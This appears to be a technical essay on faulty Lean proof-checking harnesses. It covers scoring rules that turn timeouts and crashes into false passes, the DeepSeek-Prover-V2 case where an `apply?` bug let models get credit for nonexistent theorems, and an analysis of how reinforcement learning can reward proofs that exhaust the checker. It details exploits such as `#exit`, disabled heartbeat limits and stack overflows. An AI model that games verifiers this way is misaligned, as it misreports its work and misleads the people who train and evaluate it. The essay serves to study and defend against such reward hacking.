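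Loading Mathlib often takes longer than checking a proof, so harnesses reuse as much as they can. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes the server that checked proofs during the training of the Kimina-Prover models. The server keeps a pool of REPLs that have already loaded their imports, and sends each proof to one whose imports match. On 9,419 proofs with 64 processor cores, this cut the average time per proof from 0.099 to 0.051 seconds. The cache stores imports, not verdicts, so it cannot by itself return an old verdict for a new proof.

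A harness that stores verdicts can turn a missing result into a pass by reading an old verdict. Suppose each worker writes its verdict to a file named after the theorem, and the harness reads the file when the worker stops. The first attempt on a theorem is valid and leaves a pass in the file. On the second attempt, the operating system kills the worker before it writes anything, and the harness reads the first attempt's pass. The same thing happens if the harness checks for a compiled `.olean` file and an earlier run has left one. A cache indexed by the theorem's name can return an old verdict even without a crash, because two different proofs of one theorem share an entry.

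### Killed jobs that vanish from the total

Dropping unfinished jobs can inflate the pass rate even when every counted pass is correct. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which Lean accepts 40, rejects 40, and doesn't finish checking 20 because of timeouts, crashes or memory exhaustion. The pass rate is 40%, but a harness that drops the unfinished jobs reports 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the next version of the model writes proofs that take more time or memory to check, Lean might accept 40 again but reject only 20 and leave 40 unfinished. The reported rate would then rise to 67%, although the number of accepted proofs hasn't changed.

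How much this matters depends on how many runs end without a verdict. In one test by Xin and colleagues, 5,000 proofs gave 4,708 passes, 287 failures and 5 timeouts. Leaving out the timeouts would change the pass rate only from 94.16% to 94.25%. Timeouts matter more in their comparison of AXLE's `verify_proof` with the stricter tool comparator. The two tools agreed on 100% of conclusive pairs, but comparator ran out of time on 62 of the 1,000 pairs. The paper rightly lists those 62 in a separate column, since readers who saw only the 100% could think comparator had confirmed all 1,000 verdicts.

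### Four scoring rules against the endings

The table applies four common rules to the ways a check can end. It assumes that the harness replaces a missing reply with an empty one and that Lean printed no error before it died. The exit-code column applies to Lean run from the command line. The last rule looks up the theorem's name in the environment from the current run and treats a missing answer as "absent".

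| Ending | No errors | Exit code 0 | No errors and no `sorry` | Theorem in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ordinary error, theorem stored with `sorry` | fail | fail | fail | **false pass** |
| Handwritten `sorry` | **false pass** | **false pass** | fail | **false pass** |
| Heartbeat limit, theorem absent | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Heartbeat limit, theorem stored with `sorry` | fail | fail | fail | **false pass** |
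| Recursion limit, theorem absent | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Failed allocation | **false pass** | fail | **false pass** | fail |
| Stack overflow | **false pass** | fail | **false pass** | fail |
| Memory kill | **false pass** | fail | **false pass** | fail |
| Wall-clock timeout, harness kills Lean | **false pass** | fail | **false pass** | fail |
| Preempted machine | **false pass** | **false pass** if the code treats `None` as 0 | **false pass** | fail |
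| Hang | **false pass** | **false pass** if the code treats `None` as 0 | **false pass** | fail |
| `apply?` bug in Lean 4.9.0 | **false pass** | **false pass** | **false pass** | fail |

Adding a check for `sorry` to the "no errors" rule helps catch a handwritten `sorry` but not a dead process, which reports no `sorry` either. Checking the exit code catches most dead processes. It can miss runs that end normally without a proof, such as the one in the last row, where a bug made Lean skip both the theorem and the usual warning. Jason Rute noted in Aniva's thread that such a proof passed the editor, the command-line build and lean4checker, a tool that rechecks stored theorems.

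Checking that the theorem exists catches every process that died. However, a proof with a handwritten `sorry` passes this check and also exits with code 0, so a rule that covers every row must also check the theorem's axioms.

### LeanDojo's whole-proof check

Published code shows how these rules look in practice. LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* contains a function, `check_proof`, that takes a theorem and a proof and returns true or false. It copies the theorem's source file, replaces the original proof with the new one, and runs Lean on the copy. Reduced to its skeleton, the rest looks like this:

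```
try:
    output = run_lean(copy)       # raises an exception if the exit code is not 0
    if sorry_warning_in_proof(output):
        return False
except CalledProcessError:
    return False
return True
```

Like the toy grader, `check_proof` returns `True` unless it detects a failure, but it detects failures from the exit code. A stack overflow, a memory kill and an ordinary error all produce a non-zero code, which raises the exception and makes the function return `False`. `check_proof` is therefore fail-closed for the endings that fool a message-based grader.

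`check_proof` turns off the heartbeat limit for the theorem and starts Lean without a time limit, so it will hang if a proof never finishes checking. The caller has to add a time limit, and the caller's code then determines how a timeout affects the score. The function also doesn't check whether Lean stored the theorem.

LeanDojo detects `sorry` by searching for the text `declaration uses 'sorry'` with straight quotation marks, which is how the warning appears in a sample reply from Axiom Math. Morrison's *def-hole minimal example* shows that the warning can also have backticks around the word, and LeanDojo's pattern does not match that version. Since a handwritten `sorry` causes only a warning, Lean would exit with code 0 and `check_proof` would return `True` for a proof consisting only of `sorry`.

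A second incompatibility may be hiding this one. LeanDojo starts Lean with the `--memory` flag, which fails from version 4.19 on, so on those versions `check_proof` would return `False` for every proof. Deleting the flag to fix that could expose the `sorry` problem on any version that prints backticks. A proof consisting only of `sorry` is therefore a good test to run after any such repair.

### LeanDojo's step-by-step interface

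LeanDojo's other interface, where a program sends one tactic at a time, returns a `ProofFinished` object only after Lean has replied with the text "no goals". A tactic that Lean rejects gives a `LeanError`, and a proof that contains `sorry` gives `ProofGivenUp`. Crashes and timeouts raise exceptions, `DojoCrashError` and `DojoTacticTimeoutError`, instead of returning a value, so a caller who ignores them gets a stopped program, not a pass. The default time limit for a single step is 600 seconds.

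If LeanDojo finds the process dead with exit code 137, it labels the crash "OOM", for "out of memory". But it checks the exit code only before sending a tactic and after receiving a reply. If the operating system kills Lean while a tactic is running, no reply arrives, and LeanDojo reports "Unexpected EOF" (end of file) instead. A count of memory failures based on the "OOM" label will therefore probably be too low.

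The same class initializes a flag named `is_crashed` to `False`, and nothing in the module ever sets it to `True`. A harness that caught the exceptions and then checked `is_crashed` would find no crashes. The timeout flag next to it, `has_timedout`, does work.

### Documented cases elsewhere

There seems to be no published incident in which a harness scored a Lean timeout as a pass. The closest documented case is the `apply?` bug, but Lean finished normally in that case. The lack of published incidents is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because teams seldom publish the faults in their scoring code, and a false pass leaves little for an outsider to find.

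Some open-source Lean tools keep the outcomes apart. lean-proof-auto-mcp's *verify Tool* documents four statuses: success, fail, timeout and error. Success requires that Lean finished *and* that no errors remain, so a lost reply cannot qualify. (A handwritten `sorry` still could, since it is only a warning.)

Other verifiers produce output that scoring code could mistake for a pass, though the example here is not a confirmed false pass. Inria's *Z3 reports high failure during timeout* is a bug report about Why3, a verification platform that sends proof tasks to automatic solvers such as Z3. With a limit of one second, Z3 stopped after 0.70 seconds, printed "timeout" and exited with status 0. Why3 recorded a "high failure" where the user expected a timeout, so the label was wrong but the task was not counted as proved. A harness that treated exit code 0 as proof would have passed it.

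Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has a command, `dafny audit`, that looks for gaps in a verification, such as lemmas that the author has marked as axioms or told the verifier to skip. According to the Dafny reference manual, the command normally exits with code 0 even when it finds gaps, so a script that checks only the exit code will never reject anything because of those gaps. Also according to the manual, `dafny verify` by default verifies only the files listed on the command line. If a harness lists only a fixed main file that includes the model's file, Dafny can report success without trying to verify the model's proofs.

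Dafny's exit codes may also not be enough for a grader to identify a timeout. An older help text, reproduced in docs.rs' *evmil 0.2.12*, lists codes for success, a bad command line, parse or type errors, compilation errors and verification errors, but none specifically for a timeout. Anyone building a harness on that version of Dafny should run a proof that is certain to time out and check which code it returns.

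### A small leak over 64 attempts

Even a rare fault matters when a model gets many attempts. Suppose 2% of attempts end without a verdict, and the harness passes 5% of those, perhaps because it handles timeouts correctly but mishandles one kind of crash. The chance that an attempt produces a false pass is then 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand.

Benchmarks and training runs often count a problem as solved if any attempt passes. For a problem with no valid proof, the chance of at least one false pass in 64 independent attempts is

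1 − (1 − 0.001)^64 ≈ 0.062

On unsolvable problems, the pass rate per attempt is only 0.1%, which is easy to overlook on a chart. But the harness would report about 0.8% of these problems as solved with 8 attempts each, 6.2% with 64, and 64% with 1,024.

Real attempts are not independent, since a theorem that exhausts the checker once is likely to do it again. In an extreme case with the same averages, one unsolvable problem in 50 never gets a verdict and the others always do. Each affected problem has a 96% chance of at least one false pass in 64 attempts (1 − 0.95^64). The harness then counts about 1.9% of unsolvable problems as solved, compared with 6.2% if attempts were independent, but each affected problem gets about three false passes on average.

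## A documented case: proofs accepted although no theorem existed

In spring 2025, an AI company published machine-written proofs that had passed its checks even though Lean had never stored the theorems. Lean had finished normally and reported no error. This is the best-documented case of a prover trained by reinforcement learning getting credit for a missing result.

### A surprising result from the smaller model

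DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of formalized problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The 7B model solved 13 more that the larger one missed. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper noted that the 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number, and that the larger model did not.

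The scores contained a warning sign. Both models can either reason in words before writing a proof or write the proof directly, and reasoning usually helps. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, the 7B model solved 29.6% with reasoning and 24.7% without. On PutnamBench it solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without, while the 671B model without reasoning solved only 16. (All these figures allow 1,024 attempts per problem.)

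The paper's appendix printed two of the 7B model's PutnamBench proofs. One is for a problem from 2005 about an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a × b block contains only 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. The core of the proof is three lines:

```
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
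```

The first and last lines only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The middle line contains the whole problem, and its proof is `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for useful facts and prints suggestions. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

Jiang (2025) opened the discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean chat the day the results came out. The next day Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and proved nothing else of substance. Pietro Monticone then found a third such proof among the solutions DeepSeek had released for miniF2F. People first blamed the REPL, then the editor's 500-message limit. A day later Thomas Zhu traced the fault to Lean itself.

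### How the theorem disappeared

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the proofs to a few lines, and Kim Morrison, who wrote the REPL, shortened them further. Here is Morrison's version with a new name:

```
theorem impossible : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := impossible
```

In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the theorem produces no error and no warning, although `False` has no proof. The last line then fails because `impossible` is an unknown identifier. Zhu worked out the sequence from Lean's source code:

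1. `apply?` finds nothing that finishes the proof. It prints its suggestions and fills the gap with a `sorry` that carries a "synthetic" mark. By convention, any code that inserts a synthetic `sorry` must log an error first, but `apply?` logs none.
2. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the underscore in `Type _` asks Lean to work out the level. Nothing in the theorem determines it, so Lean raises an error about a universe level that the statement does not mention.
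3. The text of this error includes the synthetic `sorry`. Lean hides such messages, on the assumption that they only repeat the consequences of an error the user has already seen.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. The next step would have sent it to the kernel, stored it and logged the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". Lean never reaches that step.

In the PutnamBench proof, `Cardinal.toNat` has the same effect as `Type _`, because cardinals also belong to universes and the proof does not specify which one. Both ingredients are necessary, since Monticone confirmed that a proof of `False` by `apply?` alone still produces the `sorry` warning in Lean 4.9.0.

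The toy grader would pass `impossible`, since the only messages are suggestions. Requiring an `env` number in the reply would not help, because the REPL finished the command.

### What the usual checks reported

The table gives the results for the short example, or for Zhu's nearly identical one, on Lean 4.9.0.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Editor | No errors and no warnings |
| `lake build --wfail`, which also fails on warnings | Exit code 0 |
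| lean4checker | Exit code 0 |
| `#print axioms` | Unknown constant |
| Use of the theorem in a later proof | Unknown identifier |
| Autograder for student homework | "Declaration not found in submission" |

lean4checker probably passed because Lean had stored no theorem for it to recheck. The autograder, by Rob Lewis, starts from a reference file that lists the theorems a student must prove, and so it noticed the gap. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, points out that `#print axioms` would have caught the fault for an unintended reason. It would not have listed `sorryAx`, but it would have complained that the theorem did not exist.

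The three published proofs behaved slightly differently from the short example. The first PutnamBench proof gave no errors or warnings. The miniF2F proof gave warnings about tactics that never ran, so a harness that rejected every warning would have caught it by luck. Zhu could not run the second PutnamBench proof as printed and suspected the paper had lost some indentation, though another user listed it among the three false passes.

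This form of the bug affected versions up to 4.12.0. Lean 4.13.0 moved the universe check later and improved error recovery, so Lean now stores the theorem with its `sorry` and logs the warning. On 4.15.0, the autograder therefore reports "Proof contains sorry". Zhu asked whether anyone had known of the bug before that change, and nobody in the thread answered. Zhu also found a variant, using a `partial` definition, that still produced no messages in the newest Lean. Two days later, Morrison reported a fix, due in version 4.20.0-rc3.

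While investigating, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that affected the other check, `#print axioms`. If a proof contained both a handwritten `sorry` and a stray universe level, Lean logged an error, but `#print axioms` reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. A harness that read only the error log could accept an invalid proof on 4.9.0, and one that read only the axioms could do so on 4.19.0. Zhu advised using both checks in the interim.

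### How much of DeepSeek's result survived

DeepSeek's main scores hardly changed. The company had released 439 miniF2F solutions, and a user called RexWang found that all but the `apply?` proof passed `#print axioms` on Lean 4.9.0. George Tsoukalas, who verifies submissions to PutnamBench, rechecked the larger model's 49 solutions with a stricter tool, and all passed. The count then fell to 47 because two of the formal problem statements contained mistakes that made them too easy.

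As for the 7B model's 13 extra solutions, a revised version of DeepSeek's paper acknowledges that the model passed several PutnamBench problems through the bug, according to posts in Jiang's thread. The posts do not give an exact number.

In one of the rechecks, David Xu ran `#print axioms` on a laptop and got two failures, both reported as "unknown constant". One was the `apply?` proof. The other was a valid proof of the theorem `mathd_numbertheory_221`. It failed because it needs almost 18 gigabytes of memory, and it passed on a larger machine.

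Upgrading Lean would have removed the original bug, but it would also have broken some proofs for other reasons. When RexWang reran the miniF2F solutions on version 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. Seven of the 73 needed only a higher recursion limit. A team that upgrades halfway through training can therefore expect its pass rate to fall for reasons unrelated to cheating.

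### An interface bug, or a failure of the usual checks

Morrison called the fault a "user interface bug" rather than a soundness bug, since nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else. In Morrison's view, any AI pipeline or homework grader has to verify that the theorem is in the environment, because a malicious user could redefine the word `theorem` to do nothing and Lean would accept the file. Patrick Massot made a similar point in Jiang's thread, saying that the main fault was in a pipeline that did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

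Rute and Zhu accepted that the kernel was sound but did not think this fully excused Lean. The proof contains only standard tactics and no redefined syntax, and it passed most of the checks that people normally run. Rute argued that Lean should supply a robust, easy-to-use grading tool, because otherwise people will not bother, and thought the case deserved a full post-mortem.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should have prevented the failure. Morrison is right about what the harness lacked, and looking up the theorem's name would have stopped all three proofs. But a competent team could have missed it, as Rute and Zhu argue. On Lean 4.9.0, the first PutnamBench proof built without errors or warnings, which is the Lean manual's test for an honest proof.

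### Did training teach the model to do this?

Ren and colleagues attributed the cardinal technique to reinforcement learning. After the bug came to light, several people on the chat still accepted that explanation but changed their opinion of the skill. Zhu described it as "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment". This explanation involves two separate claims, that training rewarded false proofs and that this reward made them more common.

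Good evidence supports the first claim. The paper describes the usual pass-or-fail reward. Huajian Xin, who left the team before the project was finished, wrote that the previous version's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 should have used the same mechanism.

The miniF2F proof is more direct evidence. It is for a problem in the validation set, which DeepSeek used for training. The paper reports that DeepSeek collected its validation results during training, except for two extra solutions in a different problem category. After the revision removed the `apply?` proof, the count for algebra problems written specially for miniF2F fell from 18 to 17, and all 18 had come from the training phase. So the training pipeline apparently accepted this false proof, and expert iteration then probably turned it into a training example.

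(One user inferred from the same change that the 671B model had written the proof, which would mean that the larger model was affected too. The paper is ambiguous on this. The table's caption credits the 671B model, but the text credits a system in which a 7B prover filled in the steps.)

The second claim is harder to establish. Xin had seen no `apply?` in the previous version's proofs, which suggests that the habit arose during V2's training. Using `Cardinal.toNat` in a problem about ordinary whole numbers also makes little mathematical sense, but it triggers the bug. One would expect such a habit if the reward had shaped it, since it raises the score without helping with the mathematics.

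On the other hand, Rute asked early on why the model did not use `apply?` everywhere, since it could "solve everything with it". Only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions contains it. Leni Aniva answered that DeepSeek probably had not trained the model for long enough. The trick also needs two ingredients, which may be part of the reason. The released files contain only one solution per problem, so they do not show how often the model tried the trick.

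Selection could also make a rare trick look common. If 1 in 500 attempts at a hard problem used the trick, the chance of at least one false pass in 1,024 attempts would be about 87%. Anyone who read only the accepted proofs would then see the trick often, even if training had not encouraged it.

The training method does not settle the question either. The 7B model's surprising results came from the mode without reasoning, which DeepSeek trained by expert iteration. The paper describes the later reinforcement learning as a way to improve the mode with reasoning. Expert iteration can spread a false pass as well as reinforcement learning can, but both models learned from data produced by expert iteration, and the paper found the habit of using cardinals only in the smaller one. The 7B model started from a different base model and had its own round of reinforcement learning, either of which could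 explain the difference. Counts of such proofs at successive stages of training would help to decide, but the original paper reports none.

All of this could have happened without the model understanding the bug. As Zhu observed, it only had to write `apply?` once to find the bug.

### The same model on a newer version of Lean

The released 7B model still produces such proofs. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested it on PutnamBench without further training. They compared ordinary sampling of whole proofs with a tree search, which breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the branches that score well. Their harness accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`.

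They then audited every proof the harness had accepted. They added `#print axioms` to the end of each file, reran Lean, and rejected the proof if the output included `sorryAx`. If the proof also contained `apply?` or one of the suspicious cardinal lemmas, they deleted that part and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled. The table shows how many of the 659 problems counted as solved before and after the audit.

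| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. With whole proofs, quadrupling the attempts seemed to solve five more problems but really solved only one more. The tree search had more false passes than plain sampling at both budgets, possibly because its score for a branch includes the share of proofs that the harness accepts, so a false pass leads the search to make more attempts on that branch. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search, and the counts come from a single run of the benchmark.

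The same audit found no dependence on `sorryAx` in accepted proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. This supports the view that the behavior is specific to DeepSeek's model and not something any prover would produce after enough attempts. All of the DeepSeek model's false passes were on PutnamBench. On one of the two physics benchmarks, it wrote proofs with the suspicious pattern for only 1 of 200 problems, and none of those proofs compiled.

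These results probably have a different cause from the Lean 4.9.0 bug, although the paper presents them as that bug persisting in a newer version. The experiments ran on Lean 4.15.0, after the fix. `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx` among the axioms of these theorems, so the theorems did exist, whereas the three from 2025 did not. On 4.15.0, Lean also logs a `sorry` warning for Morrison's short example. A more likely cause is that the scan searched the proof's source text for the word `sorry`, which `apply?` does not add there, and ignored Lean's warning. If so, checking only that the theorem existed would have missed all of these false passes.

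### Missing theorems without a bug

Even when Lean works as intended, it can skip a theorem. The command `#exit` makes Lean stop reading a file, so if a model writes it above the theorem, Lean never processes the theorem and logs only a warning about the command. A grader that checks only for errors will pass the file, and so will one that searches the text for the theorem's name.

Some developers now check the source text for this kind of manipulation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover whose training includes a "legality" check to counter reward hacking. A small parser turns the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees and compares them. The check is meant to catch altered theorems, invented axioms, and a "special compilation context", which could include `#exit`. A proof enters the training data only if it passes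 both this check and Lean.

Comparing syntax trees would not have caught DeepSeek's false proofs, because those proofs left the statements unchanged and added no axioms. The LongCat team's pipeline depends on its Lean server to catch that kind of fault. The server runs version 4.15 and sorts proofs into those that pass, those that fail and those that contain `sorry`.

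## How reinforcement learning can come to favour proofs that exhaust the checker

DeepSeek's model got its false passes through a bug that required two unusual features in the same proof. A harness that counts unfinished checks as passes is easier to exploit, because many kinds of computationally demanding proof can exhaust the checker. Whether training pushes a model toward such proofs depends mainly on three quantities, which a team can estimate for its own pipeline.

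### The expected reward

Let s be the chance that an attempt is a valid proof that the checker accepts, c the chance that its check ends without a verdict, and f the share of no-verdict runs that the harness scores as passes. If a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an attempt earns on average

expected reward = s + cf

Suppose a theorem is so hard that the model's ordinary proofs succeed 1% of the time. They nearly always get a verdict, so their average reward is about 0.01. Sometimes the model writes in a heavier style, full of case splits and automated tactics, that never succeeds but exhausts the checker 60% of the time. If the harness passes 5% of runs that end without a verdict, the heavier style gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, about three times that of the ordinary proofs.

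The heavy style earns more reward than ordinary proofs only where s is below cf, which is 3% here. On a theorem that ordinary proofs solve half the time, the heavy style would earn an average reward of 0.03 instead of 0.5, so training would discourage it.

The average value of f can understate how much reward a particular style of proof gets by exhausting the checker. Scoring code tends to treat each kind of ending consistently, for example by failing every timeout and passing every stack overflow. If one in 20 no-verdict runs is a stack overflow, and only those are passed, then f is 0.05 overall but 1 for a style of proof that reliably overflows the stack. A style that overflows the stack 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 from those runs, which is more than genuine attempts at a proof get on all but fairly easy theorems.

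### Why hard theorems are the most exposed

GRPO, the training algorithm from the example with four proofs, makes the problem worse on hard theorems because a proof's advantage depends on the scores of the other proofs in its group.

Suppose the model writes 16 invalid proofs of a theorem and the harness passes one. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242. The false pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about 3.9. If half the group passes, each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 1. In general, if k of G proofs pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k).

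| Passes among 16 proofs | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A false pass alongside eight valid proofs would get only 0.88, because nine of the 16 proofs would then have passed.

When every proof in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty verifiers, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct. So if a theorem is beyond the model's ability, the model learns from it only when a group contains a false pass. In the example above, a group of 16 heavy proofs has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

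Variants of GRPO have the same problem. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone false pass gets an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for each pass in an evenly split group. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, so a group for an impossible theorem stays in the training batch only if it contains a false pass.

A preference for proofs that exhaust the checker has to build up over many similar false passes. In the version of GRPO that Kim and Yun use, a clipping rule limits how much the model gains from shifting its probabilities in one update, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from a reference model.

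Some teams leave out the hardest theorems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,500 theorems that an earlier stage of the model proved at a moderate rate, so that most groups would contain both passes and failures. This removes many theorems the model can't prove, provided the success rates are accurate. If the harness counts stack overflows as successful proofs, an impossible theorem could appear to have a moderate success rate and be selected for training.

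### What the model controls

A prover's text largely determines how much work Lean has to do, although the prover usually has no access to the time or memory used. The prover can increase that work by writing a longer proof, calling an automated tactic on a difficult goal, or having Lean check a large calculation by `rfl`. It may also be able to change Lean's limits. The sample prompt in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* contains `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which turns off the heartbeat limit. With that header, a proof that runs too long is more likely to end at the harness's wall-clock limit, without an error message from Lean.

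Valid proofs use the same methods. The valid proof from DeepSeek that needed almost 18 gigabytes relied on calculation. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) found that 3.5% of their prover's attempts ran past a limit of 60 seconds. When they allowed 600 seconds, most of those attempts finished checking, and 58% of the ones that finished were valid proofs. An ordinary prover therefore sometimes exhausts its checker with reasonable mathematics, and training with a faulty harness can then reinforce this behaviour.

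There is some evidence that time limits affect the kind of proofs a prover writes. Kim and Yun, whose harness counts timeouts as failures, sometimes got better results with limits of 10 or 15 seconds than with 30, which they attribute to a bias toward shorter proofs. A harness that counted timeouts as successes would favour longer proofs instead.

Repeated reward is enough to make a model favour proofs that exhaust the checker, even if the model has no intention of doing so and no knowledge that a limit exists. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, assumes no access to the verifier's code.

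### False passes as training data

A false pass can also spread by imitation, because expert iteration trains the model on the proofs that passed.

Suppose the model writes 5% of its attempts at the hard theorem in the heavy style. Those attempts pass three times as often as the rest, so they supply about 14% of the saved proofs. If the model learned to match the saved proofs exactly, it would write 14% of its next attempts in the heavy style, then 32%, 59% and 81% in the following rounds. In real training, the model learns from many theorems and does not match its data exactly, so the growth would be slower.

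The choice of examples can also raise the share of false proofs in the training data. The final fine-tuning data for *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* came from challenging problems that its team had solved by tree search. Such solutions are worth saving, but hard problems yield few valid proofs to outnumber the false ones. The search may also add false passes, as it may have in Vamshi and Yang's tests.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The numbers are small, and the models cheated by overwriting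 a test harness, which is more elaborate than writing a slow proof. Still, a team that repairs its harness may not have solved the problem, because the old false passes remain in the dataset and the model has already learned from them.

### When the drift does not happen

If f is zero, the term cf disappears and exhausting the checker earns no reward. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) states such a rule. A proof gets the success reward only if Lean fully validates it, and the formula lists timeouts among the failures. The scoring code must also implement the formula correctly.

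The drift also stops if the model's writing has no effect on c. For example, if a cloud company reclaims machines at random, a harness that counts the lost checks as passes gives every style of proof the same undeserved bonus, so training doesn't favour one style over another. In practice, the bonus is seldom exactly equal, because a 60-second check is 12 times as likely as a 5-second check to be running when the company reclaims the machine.

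Training also can't reinforce something the model never does. If the harness mishandles only one rare kind of crash and no attempt ever causes it, the fault stays hidden. I wouldn't rely on this, given the number of attempts in a training run. Milikic and colleagues score 1,024 proofs per training step, or 256,000 in 250 steps. Over that many proofs, a crash with a one-in-100,000 chance per proof has a 92% chance of occurring at least once.

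### Random errors mostly slow learning

The reward in training comes from the harness that runs the proof checker, so a model can be rewarded without tricking the checker if the harness counts a timeout or crash as a success. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents training on verifiable rewards as effectively free of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That argument covers only the checker's verdict, not how the harness assigns the reward.

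Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them outside formal proof. They conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. An error is random, in their sense, if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right. In a theory by Rad and colleagues, the effect of random errors depends on one number:

J = 1 − (chance that a wrong answer passes) − (chance that a right answer fails)

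When J is positive, the model still learns, at a speed proportional to J. When J is zero, it changes in no consistent direction, and when J is negative, it gets worse.

Suppose checks end without a verdict at random, with probability c, and the harness passes a fraction f of those checks. A bad proof then passes with probability cf, and a good one fails with probability c(1 − f). These two error rates add up to c, so J = 1 − c, whatever the value of f. If 3.5% of checks end this way, learning slows by about 3.5% whether the harness passes all of them or none. This is an idealization. In Rad and colleagues' experiments on programming tasks, false passes did more damage than false failures at the same J.

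Other experiments have found that training can tolerate a surprising number of random reward errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

These results offer little comfort about timeouts and crashes, because the model's own text helps to cause them.

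### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and then planted faults in the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy was 86%. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with "Certainly" and went on doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

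To explain the difference, the researchers used the correct checker to calculate the advantage that each answer deserved. They then averaged this over the answers containing a given trigger and called the result the trigger's conditional advantage. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended on this value and on how often the model used the phrase before training:

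- Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse.
- Common triggers with a positive value led to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a positive value spread along with the good answers and also led to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a negative value died out and did no harm.

This reasoning gives mixed predictions for Lean. Automated tactics solve many real goals, so a habit of using them heavily might have a positive value and spread. A huge pointless calculation would have a negative value on theorems that the model can prove, and if it is rare, training on those theorems might eliminate it. If the model never proves a theorem, every attempt at it deserves zero reward, so there are no honest successes to discourage the pointless calculation. The model sees the statement before it writes a proof, so it could learn to use such calculations only on theorems that look hard.

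The survey also contains evidence against the drift. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a planted trigger that earned reward only half the time. A harness with f = 0.05 gives reward far less often than that. In the arithmetic task, though, the models started with about 20% of the answers right, so honest work earned substantial reward from the beginning. Wu and Tang, also in the survey, found that models turned to cheating most readily when honest work rarely earned reward.

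*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring faults. The programming tests in a standard benchmark accept some wrong programs, and training against these tests raised the training score by about 8 points without changing accuracy on separate tests. According to the survey, the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps. A fault can therefore inflate the score throughout a run without the model learning to exploit it.

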